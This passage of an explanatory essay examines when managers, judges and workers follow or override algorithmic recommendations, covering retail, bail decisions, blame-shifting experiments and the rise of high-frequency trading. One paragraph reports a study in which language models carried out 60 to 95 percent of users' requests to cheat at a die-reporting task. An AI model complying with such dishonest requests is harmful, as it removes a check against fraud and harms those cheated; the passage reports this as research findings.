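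Zara's managers seem to have kept using their old rule after the software arrived. Before then, they cut a price if the stock would otherwise outlast the clearance period, and they merged price groups to have fewer decisions to make. This rule clears the stock but can bring in less money. For example, selling 80 of 100 coats at €50 brings in €4,000, while selling all 100 at €35 brings in €3,500. Managers were more likely to depart from the software's recommendation when stock would take longer to sell, by about one percentage point for each extra week. When they did, they also tended to use fewer price groups than the system had recommended.

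Workload had opposite effects in the two kinds of country. Each additional price group made a departure 2.6 percentage points more likely where Zara owned the stores and 1.5 points less likely where franchisees did. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that managers of Zara's own stores, who all set prices at headquarters in Spain, felt they had to prove themselves in front of colleagues, while franchise managers worked apart and could hand a hard problem to the software. This explanation is a guess, and the franchise result is statistically weak, but the result for Zara's own stores suggests that busy managers don't always defer.

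Zara tried to change the managers' behaviour by changing what the software displayed. In 2011 it added clearance revenue as a share of the stock's full-price value, and adherence hardly changed. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. It rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the system least, and fell by 5 among the quarter who had followed it most. Some of that narrowing could be chance, since extreme groups tend to move back towards the average. Zara also changed the display in every country at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. But the first change had no such effect, so the second probably didn't work just by reminding managers that the tool existed.

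### Shop orders and parcels

Supermarket managers had better reasons for their overrides. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues studied 19,417 combinations of product and store in five supermarkets for *Ordering behavior in retail stores and implications for automated replenishment* (2007), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010. The managers regularly moved orders from peak days to earlier, quieter ones. The ordering software did not account for the cost of handling goods inside the store or the sales a store might gain by keeping its shelves better stocked, but the managers did.

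The researchers then wrote a rule that imitated what the managers were doing, and it outperformed them by spreading the handling work more evenly while holding a similar amount of stock. The managers had noticed something the software's designers had left out, but once the software included it, applying it by hand every day was no longer the best approach.

Other store managers change the timing of orders and gain less from it. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) examines managers who kept postponing orders when the system recommended one and rushed to order when it didn't, and treats behavioural bias as the likely cause. Someone who sees only that a manager moved an order from Friday to Wednesday can't tell which kind of override it was.

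Warehouse packers overrule software for both kinds of reason. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied warehouses of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba, where an algorithm tells workers which items to put in which box and in what sequence. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some had information that gave them a better solution. Others found the instructions too awkward to carry out exactly, or disliked them. According to slides by Imdahl, another researcher, about three-quarters of the switches were to a larger box, and packing time rose by 50% as a result.

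Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance instead of trying to make the workers obey. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the model had identified, the new algorithm reduced switches to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time by 4.5%. The original algorithm was built to fill boxes efficiently and didn't account for how people would pack them.

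### Changing the decision or changing the forecast

Two field experiments in car-parts retailing found opposite average effects from overruling the software. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied merchants, the employees who manage a retailer's range of products. When merchants could overrule the software's decisions, their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. The overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products.

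*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes an experiment in which merchants could change the sales forecast that went into a stock algorithm. Profits were 4.92% higher than when the algorithm ran without them.

The difference may come from what the merchants were allowed to change. A merchant may know that garages have started asking for a new brake pad, which helps predict demand. But software can better calculate how many to stock, given margins and storage costs. When a merchant changes the forecast, the software carries the correction through the rest of the plan, as it does when someone corrects the wheel count in the trolley factory. The two experiments also used different tools and tasks, so they can't show that this explanation is right. But *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*,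 in the journal *Management Science*, describes related work by Flicker (2025), who converted managers' forecasts into corrected estimates of demand and used those to set orders. Across eight experiments, this beat both the managers' own orders and the algorithms it was tested against.

The 2025 experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. In a web appendix, Kesavan and colleagues show that nearly all of the benefit came from the fifth of products that had earned the most the year before. The merchants' changes reduced profits for some low earners. Yet among established products, the merchants changed the forecasts for nearly the same share of lower earners (79%) as higher earners (82%). Their changes improved the forecasts most for the 521 products in the growth stage, where they cut the average squared error by more than half, but barely affected the error for established products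 as a whole.

A merchant's adjustment can make a forecast worse even when it goes in the right direction. If the forecast is 10 units too high and the merchant cuts it by 25, it is now 15 too low. More generally, let e be the algorithm's error and a the merchant's adjustment. The error afterwards is e + a, and its variance is

var(e) + var(a) + 2 cov(e, a).

The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. The adjustments reduce the variance only when

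cov(e, a) < −½ var(a).

The merchants' information has to outweigh the noise they add. In this experiment it did, since their adjustments removed about 4,130 from the variance and added 2,361. The adjustments hardly changed the forecasts' average bias, which suggests that the merchants were adding information about particular products, not just correcting a forecast that always ran high or low.

### Which overrides help

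Most planners don't do as well as those merchants. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to do harm, while downward ones usually helped, especially if they were large.

Research at the German business school KLU found a similar weakness among supply-chain planners, who changed about 5% of an AI system's forecasts. Their large increases, such as doubling the expected sales of a product in one store, were often inaccurate. Kai Hoberg, one of the researchers, suspects the planners were too optimistic, according to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers at a large retailer improved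 forecasts when there was little historical data or conditions were very uncertain, but could make them worse when stakeholders pressured them or they had the wrong incentives.

Growing products and sparse data keep coming up because past sales are a poor guide in those cases, and a person who talks to customers or suppliers may know more. That is less likely for a mature product with years of steady sales, yet managers often intervene in both. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) trace this to a habit they call naive advice weighting. People take roughly the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

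Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 umbrellas and a shop manager expects 140. A manager who always splits the difference orders 120. If the 140 was a hunch, the manager has deferred too little to the software. If the manager knows that a festival is opening next door and the software has no data on it, the manager has deferred too much. In the experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped them see when their own information was worth acting on. Telling managers this would cost most retailers little.

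### How often managers overrule

These cases conflict with a general claim that managers defer to software. Zara's managers rejected between 39% and 54% of the software's prices, mostly in favour of prices closer to those set by a rule the company was trying to replace. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca also cite a consumer electronics company whose experts were still overriding their stock system more than 80% of the time after a year. Such cases probably make overrides look more common than they are, because a company has more reason to let researchers study overrides if they are causing trouble. Even so, these overrides were far more frequent than those in Polish job centres, where hurried clerks hardly ever overruled the profiling algorithm. Zara's managers had their own established method, could count their unsold stock, and had the company's permission to reject the software's prices.

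A company that dislikes overrides can forbid them. In July 2026 Business Insider reported on Amazon's pilot of software that decides how many warehouse workers to put on each job. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, some managers ignored the recommendations and asked engineers to switch the automation off. They complained that the software lacked context. For example, it recommended staffing cuts after a brief dip in package volume, and one manager asked whether it understood that a tall, heavy man would be better at a physical job than a small woman of 67, as Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* recounts. An Amazon planning document called enforcement "our highest-leverage mechanism". Amazon disputes the report's premise. It says that the pilot covers a small number of US warehouses, that managers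 still make the final decisions, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent.

According to another of the documents, Amazon couldn't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations. This is partly right, because Amazon can't test a staffing plan that managers always change. But if Amazon enforced the plan everywhere, it couldn't compare the results with what managers would have done. The car-parts retailer avoided both problems by letting merchants adjust the forecasts for some products but not for others.

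Enforcement may also lead managers to hide their overrides. Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some warehouses had more staff than the plan allowed and had edited time records to hide the hours. If the software uses those records to plan next week's staffing, the plan will be wrong for the same reason the trolley factory's tyre order was.

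## Working out whether fear of blame drives the deference

Whoever edited the time records at Amazon's warehouses presumably expected to get in trouble for departing from the staffing plan. A manager who had the same fear but couldn't hide an override might follow the plan, and so might a manager who trusted the software. Trust lowers a manager's estimate of the chance that they are right and the software is wrong, while fear of blame doesn't change that estimate but makes them want to be surer before overriding the software.

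### The manager's own threshold

The bank's override threshold depended on what each mistake cost the bank. A manager who thinks only of their own position will use their own costs instead. Let b1 be the blame the manager expects after wrongly following the software, and b2 the blame after wrongly overruling it. If p is again the chance that the manager is right in this disagreement, overruling is the safer choice for the manager when

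p > b2 / (b1 + b2).

Suppose a manager gets four times as much blame for wrongly overruling the software as for wrongly following it. The manager's threshold for overruling it is then 4 / (1 + 4), or 80% confidence that it is wrong. If the two errors harm the organisation equally, the organisation's threshold is 50%. Fear of blame therefore leads a manager who is between 50% and 80% sure the software is wrong to follow it against the organisation's interest.

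| Blame for wrongly following | Blame for wrongly overruling | Manager's threshold | Deference due to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 50% to 90% |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 50% to 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% | 50% to 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 67% | 50% to 67% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | None |

Only the ratio matters, so an organisation can narrow the band by blaming managers less for failed overrides or more for errors made by following the algorithm. Even a partial change helps a good deal. If a manager faces 100 disagreements over yes-or-no decisions, with chances of being right that are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and that the manager judges correctly, 75 decisions turn out right with a threshold of 50%, but only 66 with a threshold of 80%. Halving the blame ratio from four to two brings the total back to about 72, because it restores the overrides the manager was surest about.

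The blame a manager expects also depends on whether anyone will discover the mistake. If the bank punished both mistakes equally but discovered only one wrongful refusal in ten, b1 would be a tenth of b2 and the threshold for overruling a refusal would be 91%.

When the software recommends approving a loan, a manager who overrules it and refuses a sound company will probably never hear about the mistake, but one who follows it may have to explain a default. Fear of blame therefore encourages overrides in these cases. A formal recommendation can counteract this if the manager can point to it after a default.

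A high threshold doesn't prove that a manager fears blame, though, because paperwork also raises it. If an override takes effort k whether or not it proves right, the threshold becomes (b2 + k) / (b1 + b2). With equal blame of 1 for each error and k at 0.5, a manager who fears neither mistake more than the other still waits until they are 75% sure before overriding. Few managers think only of themselves, and concern for the organisation can lower the threshold. If each error does the organisation harm of 10, and the manager gives that full weight alongside blame of 1 for wrongly deferring and 4 for wrongly overriding, the threshold falls from 80% to 56%.

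### Experiments on handing over a decision

The formula assumes that managers expect less blame when someone or something else makes the choice. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with groups of four students in Zurich. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or keep 9, give 9 to the second player and leave 1 each for the other two. The first player could also hand the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. Afterwards one of the last two players, picked at random, could spend 1 point to deduct up to 7 points from the others. Each point was worth three Swiss francs.

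First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. The students seem to have expected this, as 17% of first players delegated when nobody could punish (6 of 35) and 56% when punishment was possible (20 of 36). Delegating also earned first players the most, at 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one.

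In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Players who delegated and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 for those who chose it directly. Using the die removed about a third of the punishment, even though a die has no intentions and can't be punished, while delegating to a person had removed more than two-thirds. Software probably falls between the two, since it is harder to blame than a colleague but seems to have more of a reason for its choice than a die.

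A person can take on blame without having had much power. Oexl and Grossman (2013) let an intermediary choose only between two unfair outcomes. Punishers still blamed the intermediary more than when the first player chose directly, but not when the intermediary only started a random draw. A manager who must sign off on recommendations without an acceptable alternative may be in the intermediary's position, taking blame for someone else's choice of system.

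*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared delegation to people with delegation to machines. The 149 participants at a German university solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whose answers would determine another participant's payment. They could use their own answers or delegate, to another participant in one group and to an algorithm in the other. The algorithm was set to perform as well as the people in the room. The affected participants could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4), and stated in advance what they would do for each combination of choice and result.

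They gave rewards on average even after a bad result, so less punishment here means a larger reward. In the group with human agents, decision-makers who failed by themselves received 7.29 units and those whose agent failed received 8.26, a difference that could easily be chance. In the machine group the figures were 8.53 and 12.96, a statistically significant gap worth about 44 cents. But Feier and colleagues didn't report testing whether the gap was larger for machines than for people, and a significant gap in one group but not the other doesn't show that it was. Participants also didn't clearly delegate more to machines. In the machine group 56% delegated, against 46% in the human group, a difference that could also be chance. The best predictor of delegation was how many puzzles people thought they had got wrong.

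This result and the earlier experiment, in which people punished decision-makers equally for following selfish advice from an AI or a human, suggest that handing over a choice reduces blame, but that handing it to a machine rather than a person reduces blame little further, if at all. A consultant's report might protect a manager from blame just as well.

People may also use a machine to avoid blaming themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten private die rolls and paid them one cent per spot reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about 75% when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about 50% when they chose example data to train it, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize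 profit". A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced similar figures.

Nobody in that experiment could see the rolls or punish a cheat, so it measures dishonesty rather than blame by others. It does show that people find it much easier to seek a bad result when they don't have to spell it out. A manager who would never order staff to turn away risky but deserving borrowers might turn up a setting called "loss reduction". In later studies with written instructions, participants asked machines for about as much cheating as they asked of people in the die game, and only slightly more in a game about tax. The agents' compliance differed much more. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, compared with 60% to 95% for language models that newer ones have since replaced. A human subordinate who refuses an order forces the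 manager to take a position, and delegating to software can remove that check.

Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, found little sign that people pass unpleasant decisions to an algorithm. They asked 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany to imagine being a company's chief information officer and to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. They told some participants that the predictions would decide promotions and others that the predictions would decide dismissals. Everyone could let an algorithm make the predictions instead. If people use algorithms to escape responsibility, they should choose the algorithm more often for dismissals.

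Only 23% of participants chose the algorithm. The share was 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that chance could easily explain. Seeing the algorithm's past results mattered more. Of those who saw them in ten practice rounds, 15% chose it, compared with 30% of the others, although its average error was about the same as a person's. In this setting, aversion to the algorithm outweighed any wish to avoid blame. But Maasland and Weißmüller varied how unpleasant the decision was, not how much blame would follow. No engineer actually lost a job, and participants would never have to explain their choice to a boss or colleague. The result counts against the idea that people instinctively hand over unpleasant tasks, but it is weaker evidence about managers who expect consequences.

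### Kentucky's bail recommendations

To detect outside a laboratory whether people use a recommendation as cover from blame, a researcher needs a case in which a recommendation is introduced but the information behind it stays the same. Albright found one in Kentucky. From March 2011 to June 2013, officials there used a single points checklist to assess whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a previous conviction for a violent crime added one (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Scores from 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. An official described the case to a judge by telephone, giving the risk level but not the number of points, and the judge set bail within a few minutes.

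A law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could depart from the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". About 90% of defendants were rated low or moderate risk, but judges had been giving lenient bail in only 32% of cases.

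Albright derived different predictions from two theories. If recommendations matter only because they give judges information about risk, this one should have changed nothing, since judges already had the risk levels. If recommendations also change the consequences a judge faces for a mistake, lenient bail should have become more common in the low and moderate groups. The second prediction depends on only lenient mistakes being visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the error, but nobody can show that a person who stayed in jail would have behaved well. A judge who followed an official recommendation can pass some of the blame for a visible mistake to the legislature.

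The data covered about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail among low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 31% by about 15 percentage points, relative to high-risk defendants. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points was nearly as risky as someone with 14, but only the person with 13 received the recommendation.

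| Border between risk levels | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (recommendation on one side only) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

A gap already existed at the border between moderate and high risk before the law, partly because judges treated the two labels differently. It grew by 6.2 points once the recommendation applied on one side of the border. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have previously ignored, so part of the growth could have come from judges using that information.

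Albright corrected for that by using the border between low and moderate risk. Defendants on both sides of it received the same recommendation, so any growth in the gap there should reflect greater use of the labels. The gap before the law was about 80% of the gap afterwards, which implies that judges were already using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Just above the border the rate was 16%, so this is an increase of 30% to 40%. These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper. Albright's March 2024 draft put the effect at 50%, and another version put it at 40%.

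A further check used people charged with minor offences who had no risk points. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk. The share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

### What else could explain the Kentucky result

The study is strong evidence that a recommendation changes decisions even when it adds little or no information about the defendant. It is weaker evidence that blame is the reason, because Albright observed bail decisions but not what judges feared or what happened to them after a mistake. In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright claims more broadly that recommendations change the downside of certain decisions and work through preferences as well as predictions.

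The most obvious alternative to fear of blame is obedience to the law. The recommendation came from the legislature, and judges who thought the courts should respect its wishes would have granted more lenient bail even if they didn't fear blame. This explanation also fits the increase among people with no risk points, which information can't easily explain. A software supplier's recommendation to a credit manager doesn't have a legislature's authority.

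Judges may also have learned from the recommendation that the legislature considered moderate risk low enough for release. They couldn't have learned this from the label "moderate" alone, which didn't specify how likely a defendant was to miss court or how much risk the state would accept. Judges also now had to give a reason for an override, a small burden that may have mattered because these calls lasted only minutes.

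Other changes in the law are a less likely cause. The law ran to about 150 pages and required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright removed those offences from the data. Bail for high-risk defendants hardly changed. The main weakness is that the data begin less than three months before the law took effect.

Evidence about later years is harder to explain by protection from blame alone. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) summarises an evaluation by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when administrative support for the tool faded. If protection from blame had been the whole explanation, the effect should have lasted as long as the recommendation did. Encouragement from court administrators probably mattered too.

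If protection from blame did drive the change in Kentucky, it moved judges towards the policy the legislature wanted. Judges had been setting money bail for most people whom the state's own checklist rated low or moderate risk, perhaps because only leniency could embarrass them. Deference driven by fear of blame can therefore correct a distortion that the same fear caused earlier. Whether it does depends on who wrote the recommendation and whether their aims were sound.

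### Judges under public scrutiny

Elections change how much a judge has to fear from a mistake without changing the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again changed little. The sample in their appendix covers 38,953 hearings and 55 judges, 17 of whom faced re-election in 2017.

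Trust can't easily explain a rise in deference that ends with the election, because the judges had no reason to think the algorithm had become more accurate for a few months. But they might have become harsher before the vote even without an algorithm, and a judge who detains more high-risk defendants will appear to follow more recommendations to detain. To show that judges wanted the algorithm's protection in particular, we would also want evidence that they detained no more people than usual against its advice.

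Publicised crimes have pushed some judges away from the algorithm. The weaker judges in the earlier bail study became harsher after a released defendant was arrested for a violent crime, and Albright notes that this too could reflect visible mistakes having worse consequences for judges. Both results make sense if scrutiny pushes judges towards the option whose errors stay hidden, since the algorithm recommends that option in only some cases.

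Esthappan's interviews show how judges use a score when they want to justify a decision. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban US courts, for 52 minutes on average, and watched about 50 hours of hearings in one of them. The judges had many cases, little information and a duty to protect the public while imposing the lightest conditions they could. Those in two of the counties also had to stand for re-election.

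A judge whom Esthappan calls Hall admitted using the score to justify releasing a defendant when the victim wanted the person locked up. Hall would explain that the law and the score guided the decision. Other judges spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, against making a decision that would put you in it the next day. Most of the hearings Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment would guide the judge. When judges wanted a different result, they said "despite the" score and gave a brief reason. Being harsher than the score indicated did not hurt them politically.

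Judges who choose which scores to mention are protecting themselves, but they aren't necessarily deferring. Some had made up their minds before they cited the number. The same interviews contain clear examples of the other two reasons for following a system. One judge, Brown, described having no time to read a file and going straight to the score. Another, Miller, thought the score was more accurate than a judge's gut for defendants who were going to be released anyway. An investigator who read only these judges' hearing transcripts would find the same reference to a validated tool each time.

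The interviews have the usual limits of self-reports. The 27 judges were 44% of those handling such hearings in the four courts, and those who agreed to discuss risk scores may have stronger views than their colleagues. But judges have little reason to falsely say they use a supposedly neutral tool for political protection, so their admissions deserve some weight.

### From judges and students to managers

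None of these studies followed practising managers whose own careers depended on the decision. How well the findings apply to a particular manager depends mainly on which mistakes are visible. A credit manager is much like a bail judge, since defaults are visible and wrongful refusals aren't. The same is true of a recruiter who rejects applicants or an insurer who blocks suspicious claims. But a warehouse manager's staffing mistakes are visible by the evening either way, because surplus workers stand idle and a shortage makes parcels leave late. Following the staffing plan therefore offers less protection from blame, unless the manager's boss checks only whether the plan was followed.

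Managers also answer to someone who can look beyond the recommendation. Voters may know only that a judge released a person who then committed a crime, but a head of risk can open the file, see that the credit manager knew about the haulage company's new contract, and ask why they followed the score anyway. In a well-run firm, following the recommendation should therefore protect a manager from blame less reliably than it protects a judge. It could protect the manager more reliably if the head of risk reads only a monthly list of overrides.

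The source of the recommendation also matters. Kentucky's judges could point to an elected legislature they had no power over. A manager who bought the software, chose its settings or recommended it to the board may be blamed for its mistakes, while a branch manager who had no say in the purchase has a better excuse.

The laboratory results need more adjustment before they can be applied to managers. The Zurich students gave up the decision before anyone had made it, whereas a manager usually sees the recommendation and can still reject it. People will probably be less forgiving of a manager who recognised a bad recommendation and followed it. The stakes were also small, at about 13 francs for choosing the unfair split, and nobody's reputation was involved. Bartling and Fischbacher also ran a version with ten rounds, in which the pattern of punishment held and delegation rose from 53% in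 the first five rounds to 66% in the last five. That suggests people learn to shift blame. But the players changed groups every round, so they couldn't notice, as a manager's colleagues would, that the same person kept delegating the difficult choices.

These differences don't all push the results in the same direction, so a percentage from Zurich or Kentucky can't serve as an estimate for a bank. The studies do show that people can escape some blame by handing over a choice, that many will do so when they expect punishment, and that an official recommendation can change professionals' decisions even when it gives them little information about the case. Finding out whether that is happening in a particular firm means examining the firm's own records.

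### Signs of cover in an organisation's records

Cover and trust predict different things about when managers overrule the software and what they write down.

| What to examine | If managers want cover | If managers trust the system |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and messages about cases where they followed | Serious doubts about particular outputs | Few doubts, or doubts that a check resolved |
| Overrides in each direction | Rare where a mistake would be visible, common where it would stay hidden | In line with the system's accuracy for each kind of recommendation |
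| The months after a boss punishes a failed override | Fewer overrides, even in unrelated kinds of case | Little change |
| The months after the system's own error becomes public | Little change, unless someone took the blame for following it | More overrides |
| Data that staff enter | Changes that produce the output they wanted | Corrections that make the data more accurate |
| Decisions that nobody can trace to a manager | More overrides | No difference |

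The most direct of these signs is a manager privately doubting a recommendation but formally complying with it. In a national survey of US judges by DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 63% always or often agreed with risk scores, while 79% always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. Some judges therefore seem to comply more often than they agree. But doubt alone doesn't show that a manager was wrong to follow the system. If the bank wants credit managers to overrule a refusal only when they are at least 90% sure it is wrong, a manager who writes "I'm fairly sure this one is fine" and refuses anyway may be doing what the bank wants. The investigator has to compare the strength of the doubt with the organisation's threshold, and find out whether the manager had time to act on the doubt.

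If deference rises after a newspaper reports a mistake, the investigator should check whether a manager or the software made it. A report about a manager who overruled the software and lost money might both frighten colleagues and teach them that such overrides are unwise. Learning should mainly increase deference in similar cases, whereas fear will probably increase it in others too. If the software made the mistake, managers who had trusted it should overrule it more often. Managers who keep following it probably have a reason other than trust, but that reason may be lack of time rather than fear of blame.

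Staff sometimes change a system's inputs so that it recommends what they already wanted. Esthappan cites earlier research that found court officers doing this with risk assessments, which is known as "criteria tinkering". It lets them make their own choice and attribute it to the system, which suggests that they value protection from blame more than the advice. Correcting a wrong stock count, as the worker in the trolley factory should have done, also changes the recommendation, so the investigator needs to check whether the new figure was accurate.

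The bank could also try to measure the band directly by asking its credit managers, whenever they disagree with the score, to write down how sure they are before deciding what to do. After a few hundred disagreements, it could see how sure managers need to be before they overrule the score. If the bank's threshold for a group of loans is 50% and managers rarely act until they are 80% sure, something is making them defer too much. To test whether paperwork is the cause, the bank could stop requiring a written justification from half the managers, chosen at random, while still recording who overruled what. If their threshold hardly moves, fear of blame becomes the likelier cause.

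The managers will answer honestly only if the head of risk can't see the answers. A manager who writes "70% sure" and then follows the score has created evidence against themselves if the score turns out to be wrong. Writing "50%" is the easiest way to avoid that, and a manager who fears blame has the most reason to do it. The bank would then mistake its managers' distrust of it for a lack of confidence in their own judgement.

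## How trading decisions passed from people to algorithms

High-frequency trading (HFT) firms trade their own money and hold positions only briefly. Their software responds to a new price in about a millionth of a second, so nobody at the firm can stop and write down how sure they are about a single trade, as a credit manager who disagrees with a score can. Because managers defer to the software on nearly every purchase and sale, HFT can look like an extreme case of people using algorithms to avoid responsibility.

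High-frequency trading (HFT) makes up just over half of US share trading by volume, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. *Constructing Envelopes* (Marti, Lawrence and Steele) puts the figure for 2009 at more than 60%. Both figures are estimates, because public data don't show whether a person or an algorithm placed an order (MacKenzie 2018, *Material Signals*).

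Estimates of HFT's share of European trading depend heavily on how HFT is defined. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, estimated that HFT made up between 24% and 43% of the value traded in 100 shares in May 2013, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014). The lower figure counts only firms that specialise in HFT, while the higher one includes fast trading by others, such as banks. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reports that HFT produced 76% of all orders under the broader definition. HFT's share of orders is much larger than its share of trades because HFT firms constantly cancel and replace orders.

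### What a market maker earns and loses

For each share, an exchange keeps an order book, an electronic list of the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell. The highest price anyone will pay is the bid, the lowest price anyone will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trader in a hurry accepts a price already in the book, while a more patient one adds a new price and risks that nobody will accept it.

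A market maker keeps a bid and an ask in the book and hopes to earn the spread between them. Suppose an HFT firm makes a market in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. It bids $50.00 and asks $50.02. If the fund is worth the midpoint, $50.01, the firm gains 1 cent on every share it buys or sells. Buying 100 shares and selling 100 brings in $2.

Then good news raises the fund's value by 5 cents, to $50.06. Until the firm cancels its old ask, anyone can buy at $50.02, and the firm loses 4 cents on each share it sells. Traders call such an out-of-date price stale, and trading against it "picking off" the market maker. One stale sale wipes out the gain from four ordinary trades of the same size.

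Let s be half the spread, J the size of the jump in value, and q the share of the firm's trades in which someone picks it off. An ordinary trade earns s and a stale one loses J − s, so the firm breaks even when

(1 − q) × s = q × (J − s),

which simplifies to

s = q × J.

If prices jump by 5 cents and the firm gains 1 cent on each ordinary trade, it breaks even when one trade in five happens at a stale price. If slow equipment raises that to two in five, the firm needs to gain 2 cents on each ordinary trade to break even, and a faster rival that still charges 1 cent will take its business. The formula ignores fees and the small payments many exchanges make to market makers, but it shows why latency, the delay between an event and a trader's response to it, matters so much.

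### From a new price to a cancelled order

News of a price change usually comes from Chicago, where traders deal in S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value depends on the index. Futures prices tend to move slightly before the fund's price does in the New Jersey data centres where most US share trading takes place. Most of the timings in this example come from MacKenzie's interviews with 194 people in and around the markets, including 54 who had worked in high-frequency trading.

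| Time after the futures price jumps | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A burst of buying in Chicago raises the futures price |
| About 4,000 microseconds | The news reaches New Jersey, 1,200 kilometres away, by microwave |
| Up to 1 microsecond later | The market maker's computer sends a message cancelling the $50.02 ask |
| A few microseconds after that | The exchange receives the cancellation and rivals' orders to buy at $50.02, and handles them one at a time |
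| About 200,000 microseconds | A person watching a screen could begin to react |

If the exchange processes the market maker's cancellation before a rival's order, the market maker can post a new ask of $50.07. If the rival's order is processed first, the market maker sells at $50.02 and is told that its cancellation came too late. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said in 2011 that responding in five microseconds (millionths of a second) was good enough, but by 2016 the same person needed to respond in under one.

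### How people lost each part of the job

Until the mid-1990s, almost all US share trading needed a person, usually on the telephone or on a trading floor. Exchanges began sending orders electronically before they began trading electronically. From 1978, a system linked the US exchanges so that a trader on one could send an order to another, where a person had two minutes to answer, later cut to 30 seconds. In 1982 Nasdaq, a market in which market makers posted prices on screens, began sending them small orders electronically.

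Many of those market makers stopped responding during the 1987 crash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, then required them to fill small orders at the prices on their screens. These orders were delivered automatically, but market makers still changed their prices by hand, which was now too slow. Freelance traders soon noticed and began trading at outdated prices before the market makers could change them. By the mid-1990s there were as many as 2,000 of these "bandits", as the market makers called them.

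In 1995 a brokerage that served the bandits opened Island, an electronic trading venue. Its computer matched buyers and sellers in under two thousandths of a second, while Instinet, an older electronic system, took a couple of seconds. Island also broadcast every change in its order book in a form other computers could read. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a specialist still had to approve each trade, usually by pressing a key, and confirming a cancelled order could take several seconds. Island's order book could change faster than anyone could read it, so traders needed software to follow it.

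Smaller price steps then made market making unprofitable for people who updated their prices only a few times a minute. In the mid-1990s, prices on Nasdaq moved in eighths of a dollar, and market makers tacitly kept the spread as wide as 25 cents. Island allowed steps of 1/256 of a dollar, and in 2000 and 2001 the SEC cut the standard step to one cent. With a 25-cent spread, a market maker who is slow to react to a 5-cent jump still makes money on the trade. With a one-cent spread, the market maker loses 4.5 cents a share on the same jump and needs nine ordinary trades to recover the loss.

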